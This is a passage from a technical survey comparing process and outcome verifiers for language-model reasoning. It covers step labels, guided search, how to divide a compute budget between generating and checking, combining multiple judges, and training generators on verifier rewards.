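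*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of step-by-step verification with guarantees. Its verifier estimates the value of a partial answer, which for right-or-wrong tasks is the chance that the generator will complete it correctly. If these estimates are exact, the system can choose each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step times the value of the resulting partial answer. The finished answers then have the same distribution as the generator's right answers.

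When the verifier's values are inexact, errors accumulate. In one example, the generator picks each letter at random from a, b and c, and a string is valid if it contains no c. If the verifier overrates every partial string ending in a by 10%, the system picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,238 a's, nearly five standard deviations too many. The strings are all valid, but they are not the ones the generator would typically have written.

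In another example, the verifier's estimate lags one step behind. The estimate doesn't help the generator choose the next step, so the results are the same as with no verifier. It could still show that the previous step was bad, but only a system that can backtrack can use that information.

Their algorithm, VGB, moves forward and backward at random. At each move it either stays put, with probability one half, or picks among these options:

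- Add a next step, with weight equal to the generator's probability for that step times the value of the extended answer.
- Remove the last step, with weight equal to the value of the current partial answer.

Suppose the current value is 0.2 and there are two equally likely next steps, with values of 0.1 and 0.3. Their weights are 0.05 and 0.15, and the weight for going back is 0.2, so when the system moves, it goes back half the time. If the next steps' values were only 0.02 and 0.06, the current value would look too high, and the system would go back 83% of the time.

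Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a fixed factor of the true value and the final check is exact, the finished answers have very nearly the right distribution. Larger estimation errors slow the search but don't make the result worse. The number of moves per run grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, and the basic version also needs repeated runs because a run can end on an incomplete answer. This takes a lot of computation, but far less than the exponential amount needed to sample whole answers.

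The experiments were small, and none involved mathematical reasoning. On Python test cases written by a 0.5-billion-parameter model, VGB reproduced the right mix of test lengths with an error of 70, compared with 92 for guidance without backtracking. The two methods were about equal on the mix of data types and the share of distinct tests. Most of the improvements required extra computation.

### Do verifiers need step labels to learn?

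Checking each step can reduce the number of samples a model needs when answering, but the model doesn't necessarily need step labels in training. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible solutions, reinforcement learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from steps by a factor that is at most polynomial in the number of steps, not exponential. That factor can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, ten-step problems would need 100 times as much data.

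The experiments on trained verifiers are consistent with this. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds of verifier for a 70-billion-parameter generator on GSM8K. The generator wrote 96 solutions per problem. For each final answer, the system added up the verifier's scores for the solutions that reached it, then returned the answer with the highest total. People then checked the reasoning in a sample of solutions with correct answers.

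| Selector | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The process verifier and the outcome verifier did about equally well, even at avoiding faulty reasoning. The outcome verifier's step-by-step predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising valid steps is easier for the model to learn than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Their process verifier also began training from the outcome verifier's parameters, which would make the two more alike.

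Lightman and colleagues reached a different conclusion six months later, using a generator based on GPT-4 and the harder MATH problems. Their process verifier beat both the outcome verifier and majority vote at choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process verifier chose a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for majority vote.

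These two verifiers had different training data, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process verifier as a substitute for human labellers and trained three kinds of small verifier on the same solutions:

- One learned from the large verifier's label for each step, up to the first mistake.
- One learned only whether the large verifier had found any mistake.
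- One learned only whether the final answer was right.

Verifiers trained on step labels performed best at every training set size, and those trained on final-answer labels performed worst. The gap between the two outcome-trained verifiers suggests that solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning had hurt the one trained on final answers. The remaining gap, between the better outcome-trained verifier and the step-trained one, shows the value of knowing where a mistake is. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, so a label that only marks a solution as wrong adds little information.

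Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier study to the amount of data. In their results, a few step labels and many outcome labels give similar performance. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions, while their outcome verifier trained on 96 solutions to each of about 7,000 problems. This explanation is persuasive, but it also means the controlled comparison favors step labels, because it holds the number of solutions equal even though people have to be paid to mark steps and an answer key is nearly free. Choosing which solutions to label reduces the cost. Lightman and colleagues estimate that labelling mainly the wrong solutions that their verifier had scored highly made the data 2.6 times as efficient.

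### Why automatic step labels can mislead

Labels from continuations avoid the cost of human marking, but they measure whether a model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. Suppose a model generates eight continuations from each step and labels the step right if any of them succeeds. On a hard problem, each continuation might succeed 10% of the time from a right step and 5% of the time from a wrong one. The right step would then be labeled right 57% of the time and the wrong step 34% of the time, so a right step would be only 1.7 times as likely to get that label as a wrong one.

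Zhang and colleagues tested this by labelling the same 860,000 solutions both with continuations and with a language-model judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on each set of labels, and a third on 264,000 examples from PRM800K. They then measured each verifier's accuracy when choosing among eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks, and its performance on ProcessBench, where it has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on faulty and sound solutions.

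| Verifier | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2% | – |
| Process, 7 billion, continuation labels | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Process, 7 billion, model-judge labels | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Process, 7 billion, human labels | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Process, 7 billion, filtered labels | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| Outcome, 72 billion | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| Process, 72 billion, filtered labels | 69.3% | 78.3 |

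Of the three kinds of labels, human labels gave the best error detection, despite having the smallest training set. Continuation labels did worst, mainly because the verifier trained on them often rejected sound solutions to hard problems. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, that verifier accepted only 54% of sound solutions, compared with 95% for the verifier trained on the judge's labels.

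The "filtered" verifiers trained only on solutions where the continuations and the judge agreed on where the mistake was. In a test on the 860,000 solutions, filtering kept about 40% of the data, and training on that subset worked about as well as training on all of the data with the judge's labels.

Rahman and colleagues found that an answer key can make a model judge's labels less accurate too. A judge that knows the right answer tends to approve bad steps in solutions that reach it and reject good steps in solutions that don't. Their verifier, trained on majority verdicts made without an answer key, scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for one trained on verdicts from a judge that had the key. The difference is small, but it suggests that repeated checking can replace the key. The majority verdict matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for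 a single verdict.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In the table above, the outcome verifier and the larger process verifier are almost equally good at choosing right answers (68.9% and 69.3%), but the process verifier is much better at finding mistakes (78.3 versus 38.9). Best-of-n accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a verifier checks reasoning.

A verifier can score higher on best-of-8 accuracy by checking poorly. Suppose the generator's only right answers to a problem come from faulty reasoning. A perfect process verifier would reject them all, while a verifier that ignored the reasoning might choose one and be counted as correct. This may be why, of the first three verifiers, the one trained on human labels was best at detecting errors but had the lowest best-of-8 accuracy, though the differences in accuracy are small.

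Uesato and colleagues give an example of a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The solution correctly gives six masks a day, then states that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two to get 12, which is right. The error doesn't matter to someone who only needs the number, but it might confuse a pupil learning from the solution.

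Zhang and colleagues found that solutions with a right answer but a faulty step become more common as problems get harder, and that most verifiers miss the mistake. On 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems, where the faulty step was known, a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on continuation labels found the mistake in 1% of cases, and one trained on human labels found it in 28%. The filtered verifiers found it in 56% and 65%.

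The same study found that some process verifiers had become more like outcome verifiers. For four open models, the last step received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. A solution's overall score, whether the minimum or the product of its step scores, depends largely on the lowest one, so these verifiers often ranked solutions by their final answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the practice of developing process verifiers to maximize best-of-n accuracy, which depends only on the final answer.

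### Guiding the search with step scores

Process verifiers have a clearer advantage in principle when they guide generation, because outcome verifiers can't judge partial solutions as reliably. The results so far are mixed. When Uesato and colleagues chose the best candidate after every step, the error rate was 1 to 2 percentage points higher than when they ranked finished solutions.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared the two uses in more detail with PaLM 2, a Google model, on MATH. They first tried PRM800K's human labels, but even best-of-n could exploit the resulting verifier, probably because the labelled solutions came from a different generator. They therefore used continuations of PaLM 2's own solutions. Their main search method was beam search, which works as follows with a budget of 16:

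1. The generator writes 16 candidates for the first step, and the verifier scores them.
2. The system keeps the four best, and the generator writes four possible next steps for each, which gives 16 partial solutions again.
3. The system repeats this until the solutions are complete, then uses the verifier to choose a final answer.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse than best-of-n near the maximum of 256 solutions. Snell and colleagues also tested lookahead search, which has the generator write up to three more steps before scoring the current one. It generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

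The results depended on a problem's difficulty, measured by how often the generator solved it unaided. On the easiest two-fifths of problems, larger budgets made beam search less accurate but did not do the same to best-of-n. On problems of moderate to high difficulty, beam search was consistently better. On the hardest fifth, no method made much progress. Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty nearly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, not counting the computation used to estimate difficulty.

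The decline on easy problems looks like overoptimization. Some searches ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long. Guided search is especially prone to this because it selects at every step. Best-of-16 can make a given solution at most 16 times as likely as in a single sample, while keeping the best quarter of the candidates at each of ten steps can make it up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. On easy problems the generator already finds right answers, so the extra selection mostly amplifies the verifier's mistakes, while on harder problems the benefit of keeping good partial work can outweigh those mistakes.

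### Verifiers that write out their checks

Recent verifiers often write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes more compute per check and doesn't always improve accuracy. Rahman and colleagues trained one process verifier to give only a verdict for each step and another to explain each verdict first. The verdict-only verifier was slightly better at finding mistakes, scoring 67.5 compared with 65.7.

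In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier to do more elaborate checks. It breaks a solution into parts and checks them in order from the premises, running Python code where useful. It also works backwards from the answer to see whether the solution meets every condition in the problem. The table shows the share of problems solved when different verifiers chose among 128 solutions. Gaokao 2023 is a set of Chinese university-entrance problems.

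| Verifier | How it judges | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | one score per solution | 55.4% | 91.5% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2, 7 billion | a score per step | 31.0% | 57.5% | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion | a score per step | 70.2% | 95.4% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, prompted | written reasoning | 72.4% | 92.2% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
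| Qwen3, 4 billion, trained | written checks with code | 79.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% |

The trained verifier did best on three of the four benchmarks, although AIME has only 30 problems. The comparison is weak evidence on whether to judge steps or outcomes, because the models differ in size, training data and access to code. The gap between the two process verifiers in the table is larger than the gap between the better one and the outcome verifier. EurusPRM, which derives its step scores from a model trained on outcome labels, also got worse with more candidate solutions, falling on MATH-500 from 36.0% with 32 to 31.0% with 128.

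The most successful verifier in this comparison checks solutions part by part, even though its training rewarded it only for a correct verdict on the whole solution. So a verifier can learn to judge steps without step labels, as Uesato and colleagues' outcome verifier appeared to do on a smaller scale.

### Tasks where a right step is hard to define

Almost all of these experiments use mathematics, where a step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that research on process verifiers still focuses on such formal reasoning. When a model answers questions from retrieved documents, a step can be logically valid but unsupported by the documents, so the *PRO-Step* verifier checks both validity and support.

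Software agents are harder to judge step by step. Opening the wrong file may be a mistake or a useful way to rule something out. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that verifiers for agents often have to estimate an action's quality from the task's final outcome, which brings back the problems of continuation labels. Zhong and colleagues conclude that outcome verifiers tend to be better for tasks that can be done well in many ways.

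## How should a fixed budget be split between generating and checking?

A verifier that writes out its reasoning can use more computation than the generator. Many of the comparisons so far gave every selector the same candidates and did not count the verifier's computation. With a fixed budget, every check uses computation that could have produced another candidate.

### What each check displaces

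Suppose a model writes S solutions and checks each of them V times, and a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution. In units of one solution, the total cost is

C = S(1 + λV)

If λ = 1, a budget of 64 allows 64 unchecked solutions, 32 solutions with one check each, or seven with eight checks each. On a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, the probability that these pools contain a correct solution is 96%, 81% and 30%, respectively. Eight checks may be much more reliable than one, but the pool of seven usually has no correct solution to find. On a problem that the model solves half the time, seven solutions already give 99% coverage, so using the rest of the budget for checks sacrifices almost no coverage.

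### Written checks against a larger vote

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared two ways of spending the same budget. The first generates as many solutions as possible and takes a majority vote. The second generates fewer solutions, has the model check each one several times in writing, and returns the one with the best average verdict. They fine-tuned the smaller models for checking, using examples that GPT-4o wrote with access to the reference solutions.

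With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, checking each solution 32 times matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions. But each check could be twice as long as a solution, so generating a solution and checking it 32 times took 65 times as much compute as generating it alone. The table shows how much more compute the verifier needed than the vote, first to match it and then to beat it by the stated amount.

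| Model | Benchmark | Compute to match the vote | Gain over the vote | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA-Diamond | – | 2.5% | 256× |
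| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The test sets were small, so a gain of 3.8% on 128 MATH problems is about five problems, and 2.5% of 64 GPQA questions is fewer than two. In every row, though, the vote was better at low budgets and the verifier was better at high ones.

This is because the vote stops improving, which happened at about 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. Up to that point, a check takes the place of a solution that would have improved the vote. Beyond it, more solutions don't help, so even a check that takes a lot of compute is a better use of the budget. The verifier helped most on the hardest MATH problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% over the vote.

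These ratios depend on the quality of the checks. The fine-tuned Llama verifier matched the prompted version's accuracy with as little as a sixteenth of the compute. Better verifiers should therefore start to outperform the vote at lower budgets.

For systems that use written checks, Singhi and colleagues also found the best combination of solutions and checks at each budget and fitted a power law to the results.

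| Model | Best number of solutions | Best number of checks per solution | Growth in each if the budget grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | C^0.57 | C^0.39 | 14× and 6× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | C^0.75 | C^0.32 | 32× and 4× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | C^0.69 | C^0.43 | 24× and 7× |

They conclude that the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution, which is what the second exponent measures. Checking still takes a growing share of the budget, because the total number of checks grows faster than the number of solutions. In the first row, 14 times as many solutions with six times as many checks each means about 83 times as many checks in total.

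### Adding a cheap score to the vote

A reward model takes much less compute to run than a written check, because it reads a solution once and outputs only a score. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model and used it to score solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Generating 32 solutions to an AIME problem took 24 minutes on one GPU, and scoring them took less than two seconds. Scoring added 2% to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs).

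The score was not good enough to use alone, so they combined it with the vote in two ways. One was a weighted vote, the rule Uesato and colleagues used, which totals the scores behind each answer. The other, a "pessimistic" rule, takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty for having few supporters:

value of an answer = average score − 0.5 · ln N / (number of supporters + 1)

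Suppose there are 32 solutions. One answer is reached by a single solution that scores 0.95, and another by 20 solutions that average 0.70. Best-of-n returns the first answer. Under the pessimistic rule, the first answer scores 0.08 and the second scores 0.62, so the rule returns the second.

| Selector, 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
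| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-n | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic rule | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Best-of-n did worse than the vote on three of the four benchmarks, while both combinations beat the vote on all four. The improvements are small. A gain of 2.5 points on AIME 2025 is less than one of its 30 problems. The paper's margins of error are about half a point or less, but they cover only the random choice of 32 solutions from a fixed pool, not the choice of problems. Still, the combinations need almost no extra compute, so even a small gain justifies them.

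Montgomery and colleagues then compared the low-compute score with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes out its checks, on AIME 2025. Both used the pessimistic rule. With one written check per solution, the low-compute score did better at every pool size up to 128. With two checks, Heimdall's best setting, the low-compute score did better at budgets below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, roughly the compute needed to generate 35 solutions, and Heimdall did better above that. Measured in time, the crossover came at 22.5 minutes.

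The quick score's largest reported lead over written checks was 15.3 points, at a time limit of 13.8 minutes. By the paper's timings, that is about long enough to write two solutions and check each twice, or to write 16 solutions and score them, so the lead comes mostly from the number of candidates. It fell to 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes, when there was enough time for written checks of four solutions.

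### Choosing the split from a pilot

Each of these studies suggests a rule, such as voting at low budgets or adding solutions faster than checks. Iyengar tested whether any fixed rule works across tasks, and compared the rules with a plan fitted to a pilot. In the pilot, the system draws a few dozen candidates for each problem in a sample, and the developer labels each candidate right or wrong. The planner uses these labels to estimate the generators' solve rates and the verifier's error rates, puts the estimates into the success formula from the section on accept-or-reject errors, and picks the split with the highest predicted success.

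The table shows how many percentage points each method fell short of the best split in hindsight on problems outside the pilot. The figures are averages over a range of budgets.

| Method | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, public tests | MATH-500, model judges | GPQA, model judges | SWE-bench Verified, patch judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan from a pilot | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
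| Always use the strongest generator | 12.35 | 0.94 | – | – | – |
| Singhi and colleagues' exponents, adapted | 11.95 | – | 0.05 | 1.20 | – |
| One judge call per candidate | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 | – |
| Nine judge calls per candidate | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 | – |
| Accept patches that score above 0.5 | – | – | – | – | 2.62 |

Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting, while the best version of the planner stayed within about 0.8 points of the optimum in every setting. On SWE-bench Verified, a planner that assumed the same verifier error rates for every issue lost 2.36 points, while one that automatically chose between the two models of the verifier lost 0.56.

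The fixed rules are better than their 12-point losses on MATH suggest. At the smallest budgets, those two rules called for a 70-billion-parameter generator that needed more than the whole budget, so they returned nothing, a failure any developer would notice. The planner instead drew three answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems. The result is also weak evidence about Singhi and colleagues' exponents, which they fitted for a single generator that checks its own work.

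The more useful result is from SWE-bench, where filtering a single attempt lowered the success rate by about 7 points. The planner therefore used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. A fixed threshold was wrong at both ends of this range.

The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor. On MATH, its worst forecast at each budget was off by 11 points on average, yet its choices lost only half a point. If the forecasts are ten points too high for every split, the best split still ranks first. A developer therefore needs a pilot good enough to rank the splits, which is easier than predicting their accuracy.

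A pilot takes extra work because someone has to establish which candidates are correct. It also has to use the same generators as the deployed system. The best plan also depends on token prices. On CodeContests, always using the strongest model worked best if tokens from large and small models cost the same, but it lost 0.9 points if the price rose in proportion to model size.

### When repeated checks help

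A model judge may accept a solution on one call and reject it on the next. Taking the majority of several calls removes some of this randomness, but it can't remove a mistake that the judge makes on most calls. If each call accepts a given candidate with probability q, independently of the others, a majority of nine calls accepts it as follows:

| One call | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
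| Majority of nine | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated judge calls makes each candidate more likely to receive the verdict the judge usually gives it. A wrong answer that fools the judge 30% of the time is therefore more likely to be rejected, but one that fools it 70% of the time is more likely to be accepted.

Whether the panel helps overall depends on both kinds of candidate. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false positive rates of one call, and Tₖ and Fₖ those of a majority of k calls. Iyengar proves that the panel lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

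Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

The panel does harm when it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, and so lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time. Each call to the judge has a 75% chance of accepting a wrong answer from a group that makes up 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting any other wrong answer, so F₁ is 47%. With very many calls, the majority always accepts the first group and never accepts the second, so F rises to 60%. If the judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and never accepts the other 10%, T stays at 90% and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. But if each call has a 60% chance of accepting any correct answer, T rises from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% even though false acceptances also rise.

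Iyengar then measured both factors with eight language-model judges, sending each call to one of the eight at random.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Average precision ceiling | stays near 72% | 57% to 64% |
| Success with 4, 16 and 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2, +3.3 and +4.8 points |

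On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so additional judgments mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, the judges' errors were less consistent, and a majority vote removed many of them.

Even the GPQA gains hold only when the number of candidates is fixed. In the budget experiment, a judge call used as much of the budget as a new candidate. Always making nine calls lost 3.84 points on GPQA, a larger loss than from always making one. The nine calls improved each decision, but they left budget for too few candidates.

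Adding more judges quickly stops helping for the same reason. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, measured this with a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For seven judges of computer programs, φ was 0.28, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to less than 3.6 independent votes.

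A developer can also use more of the budget on a single check by letting the verifier reason for longer. Results on Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues' set of olympiad proofs, offer indirect evidence that this can help. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 judged single steps with a balanced accuracy of 56%, while o4-mini and o3, which reason at length before answering, reached 75% and 79%. These models also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

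### Combining different verifiers

Different verifiers may make different mistakes, but a simple average of their scores gives inaccurate verifiers as much influence as accurate ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) presents Weaver, a system that combines up to 33 reward models and prompted judges and weights each by its estimated accuracy.

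Weaver estimates the verifiers' accuracies with very few labels. Each verifier accepts a share pT + (1 − p)F of the candidates. If two verifiers make independent errors, the share they both accept is pT₁T₂ + (1 − p)F₁F₂, where the subscripts now refer to the two verifiers. Weaver can measure these shares without knowing which candidates are right, and it estimates p from labels on 1% of the questions. With 33 verifiers, this gives 561 equations for 66 unknown rates, and Weaver searches for the rates that fit them best.

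It then applies Bayes' rule to each candidate. Suppose p is 30%. Verifier A has T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, while B and C each have T = 0.6 and F = 0.5. A candidate that only A accepts has a 45% chance of being right. One that B and C accept but A rejects has an 8% chance. Counting acceptances would rank the second candidate higher.

| Selector, 100 answers by Llama 3.3 70B | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
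|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Oracle | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Averaging ten highly ranked reward models did worse than the vote, while Weaver closed most of the gap to the oracle. Running more than 30 verifiers on every candidate takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. This model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and added 0.57% to the compute used for generation. They trained and tested it on different questions from the same benchmarks, so a developer would need to train a new model for a new task.

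Weaver's weak point is its assumption that the judges' errors are independent. Under that assumption, if six judges with likelihood ratios of 1.8 all accept an answer, Bayes' rule multiplies its odds by 34. If the judges all make the same mistakes, their agreement should raise the odds by little more than a factor of 1.8, the factor for a single judge.

In Iyengar's reanalysis, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time on GPQA, 29 points below the 72.1% in the table. This does not directly contradict the table, because the test used an older generator, Llama 3.1 70B, and 646 GPQA questions instead of the smaller Diamond set. But the difference is large enough that a developer should test a combined verifier on the intended task before relying on it.

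Another option is to have other models solve the problem instead of judging the candidates. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) took 12 answers from Qwen3-235B and selected the one favored by a panel of models from four developers, after each panel model had solved the problem once.

| Selector | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator scores its own answers | 30.0% | 93.2% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
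| Majority vote among the 12 | 36.7% | 95.2% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| AceMath, a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 56.7% | 95.6% | – | 30.3% |
| Panel of four models | 56.7% | 96.6% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| Oracle | 56.7% | 98.6% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

The panel's lead over the vote is clearest on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad problems. Its 2.6-point lead on GPQA is within the noise, and the scores there are suspiciously low. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and the older Llama model in the Weaver experiment got 42.9% with one answer per question. The set-up may have lowered the generator's accuracy, which would leave more errors for a panel to correct.

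Liu attributes the gain to differences in the models' mistakes. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for models of one family and 0.47 for models from different developers. On AIME 2024, a vote over one answer from each of the four models gave 70.0% accuracy, while 32 answers from Qwen3 alone gave 43.3%. This comparison counts answers and does not adjust for the cost of running each model.

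Even 0.47 is a high correlation. Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 0.8% of problems. Under Liu's model of correlated errors, a correlation of 0.47 raises that to 11%. If each wrong model also has a 50% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, all four agree on it on 0.7% of problems, compared with 0.05% under independence. Voting cannot detect those errors. On GPQA, the panel was unanimous and wrong on 3% of questions.

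Liu also notes that when the models differ greatly in ability, the panel does not beat its strongest member. A developer who knows which model is best may do better using it alone. The panel is more useful when nobody knows which model is best, or when the system can decline to answer. On MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those.

### Checking only where the result can change

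A check has no value if the system would return the same answer whatever the verdict. Shu's experiment shows how many checks are like this. Seven judges voted on whether each of 3,241 programs was correct, and Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests.

Replacing one vote changes the count by at most one, so it can reverse a 4–3 decision but not a 5–2 decision. Only 16.2% of the programs had a 4–3 vote. On those, replacing a random judge raised accuracy by 11.2 points. On the rest it changed nothing, which makes the overall gain 1.8 points. Running the tests only after a 4–3 vote gives exactly the same decisions with a sixth of the test runs. How the system uses the result also matters:

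| Method | Share of programs tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven judges | 0% | 82.4% |
| Tests replace a random judge after a 4–3 vote | 16.2% | 84.3% |
| Tests replace a judge in the majority after a 4–3 vote | 16.2% | 85.6% |
| Best single judge | 0% | 87.2% |
| Tests alone | 100% | 87.6% |

The last two rows weaken the case for the panel. The tests alone did better than any combination with the judges, and they took 49 milliseconds per program, compared with 5.7 seconds for a single judge call. Shu therefore recommends testing only close votes if a developer has another reason to keep the panel and the extra check is expensive. In this experiment, the tests never rejected a correct program, because they were part of the full suite that defined correctness, so it would have made more sense to run them first and call the judges only for programs that passed.

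The same reasoning saves checks when a system chooses among answers. If 15 of 16 solutions reach one answer and the last reaches another, checking one solution per distinct answer takes two checks instead of 16. If all 16 agree, no check can change the result unless the system is allowed to return nothing. Agreement between models can also save work. Liu tested a version of the panel that asked two models first and called the other two only if the first two disagreed. It matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 answers per problem on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024.

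In step-guided search, the equivalent choice is how often to call the verifier. Chen et al. (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, adjusted the interval between checks and improved on best-of-n by up to 3.6% while cutting computation by more than half.

Computation saved on easy problems can also go to harder ones. In simulations on CodeContests, Iyengar stopped drawing programs for a problem as soon as one passed the public tests. With a separate budget for each problem, this gave about the same success rate with 5 to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on problems that still had no accepted program raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 points. The gain was small because most of the remaining problems were ones that no generator could solve.

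## What changes when the generator is trained on the verifier's judgments?

A system that selects at answer time has to generate and check extra candidates for every question. Training can do part of this computation in advance. The developer runs the selection on practice problems, then adjusts the generator's weights so that it writes the selected kind of answer on the first attempt.

### Moving selection into the weights

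The simplest method is to have the generator write several solutions to each practice problem, then fine-tune it on the ones the verifier accepts. Distilling best-of-n works the same way, but keeps only the highest-scoring of n solutions. With enough problems and a flexible enough model, one solution from the trained generator is as good as the best of n from the original.

Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected solutions. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the generator writes a group of solutions to one problem and the verifier gives each a reward. The update makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to

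advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original generator, equal to β times the KL divergence. The ideal result of training with this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward/β)

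GRPO gets no signal from a group of solutions that all earn the same reward. If the generator solves a problem with probability p, all G solutions in a group earn the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that probability is 92% at p = 1%, 43% at p = 10% and under 1% at p = 50%. Like filtering, training therefore gains little on problems that the generator almost always or almost never solves. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model earned no reward on 46% of MATH problems, and still earned none on 40% after one pass of training.

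### What is left for the verifier to select

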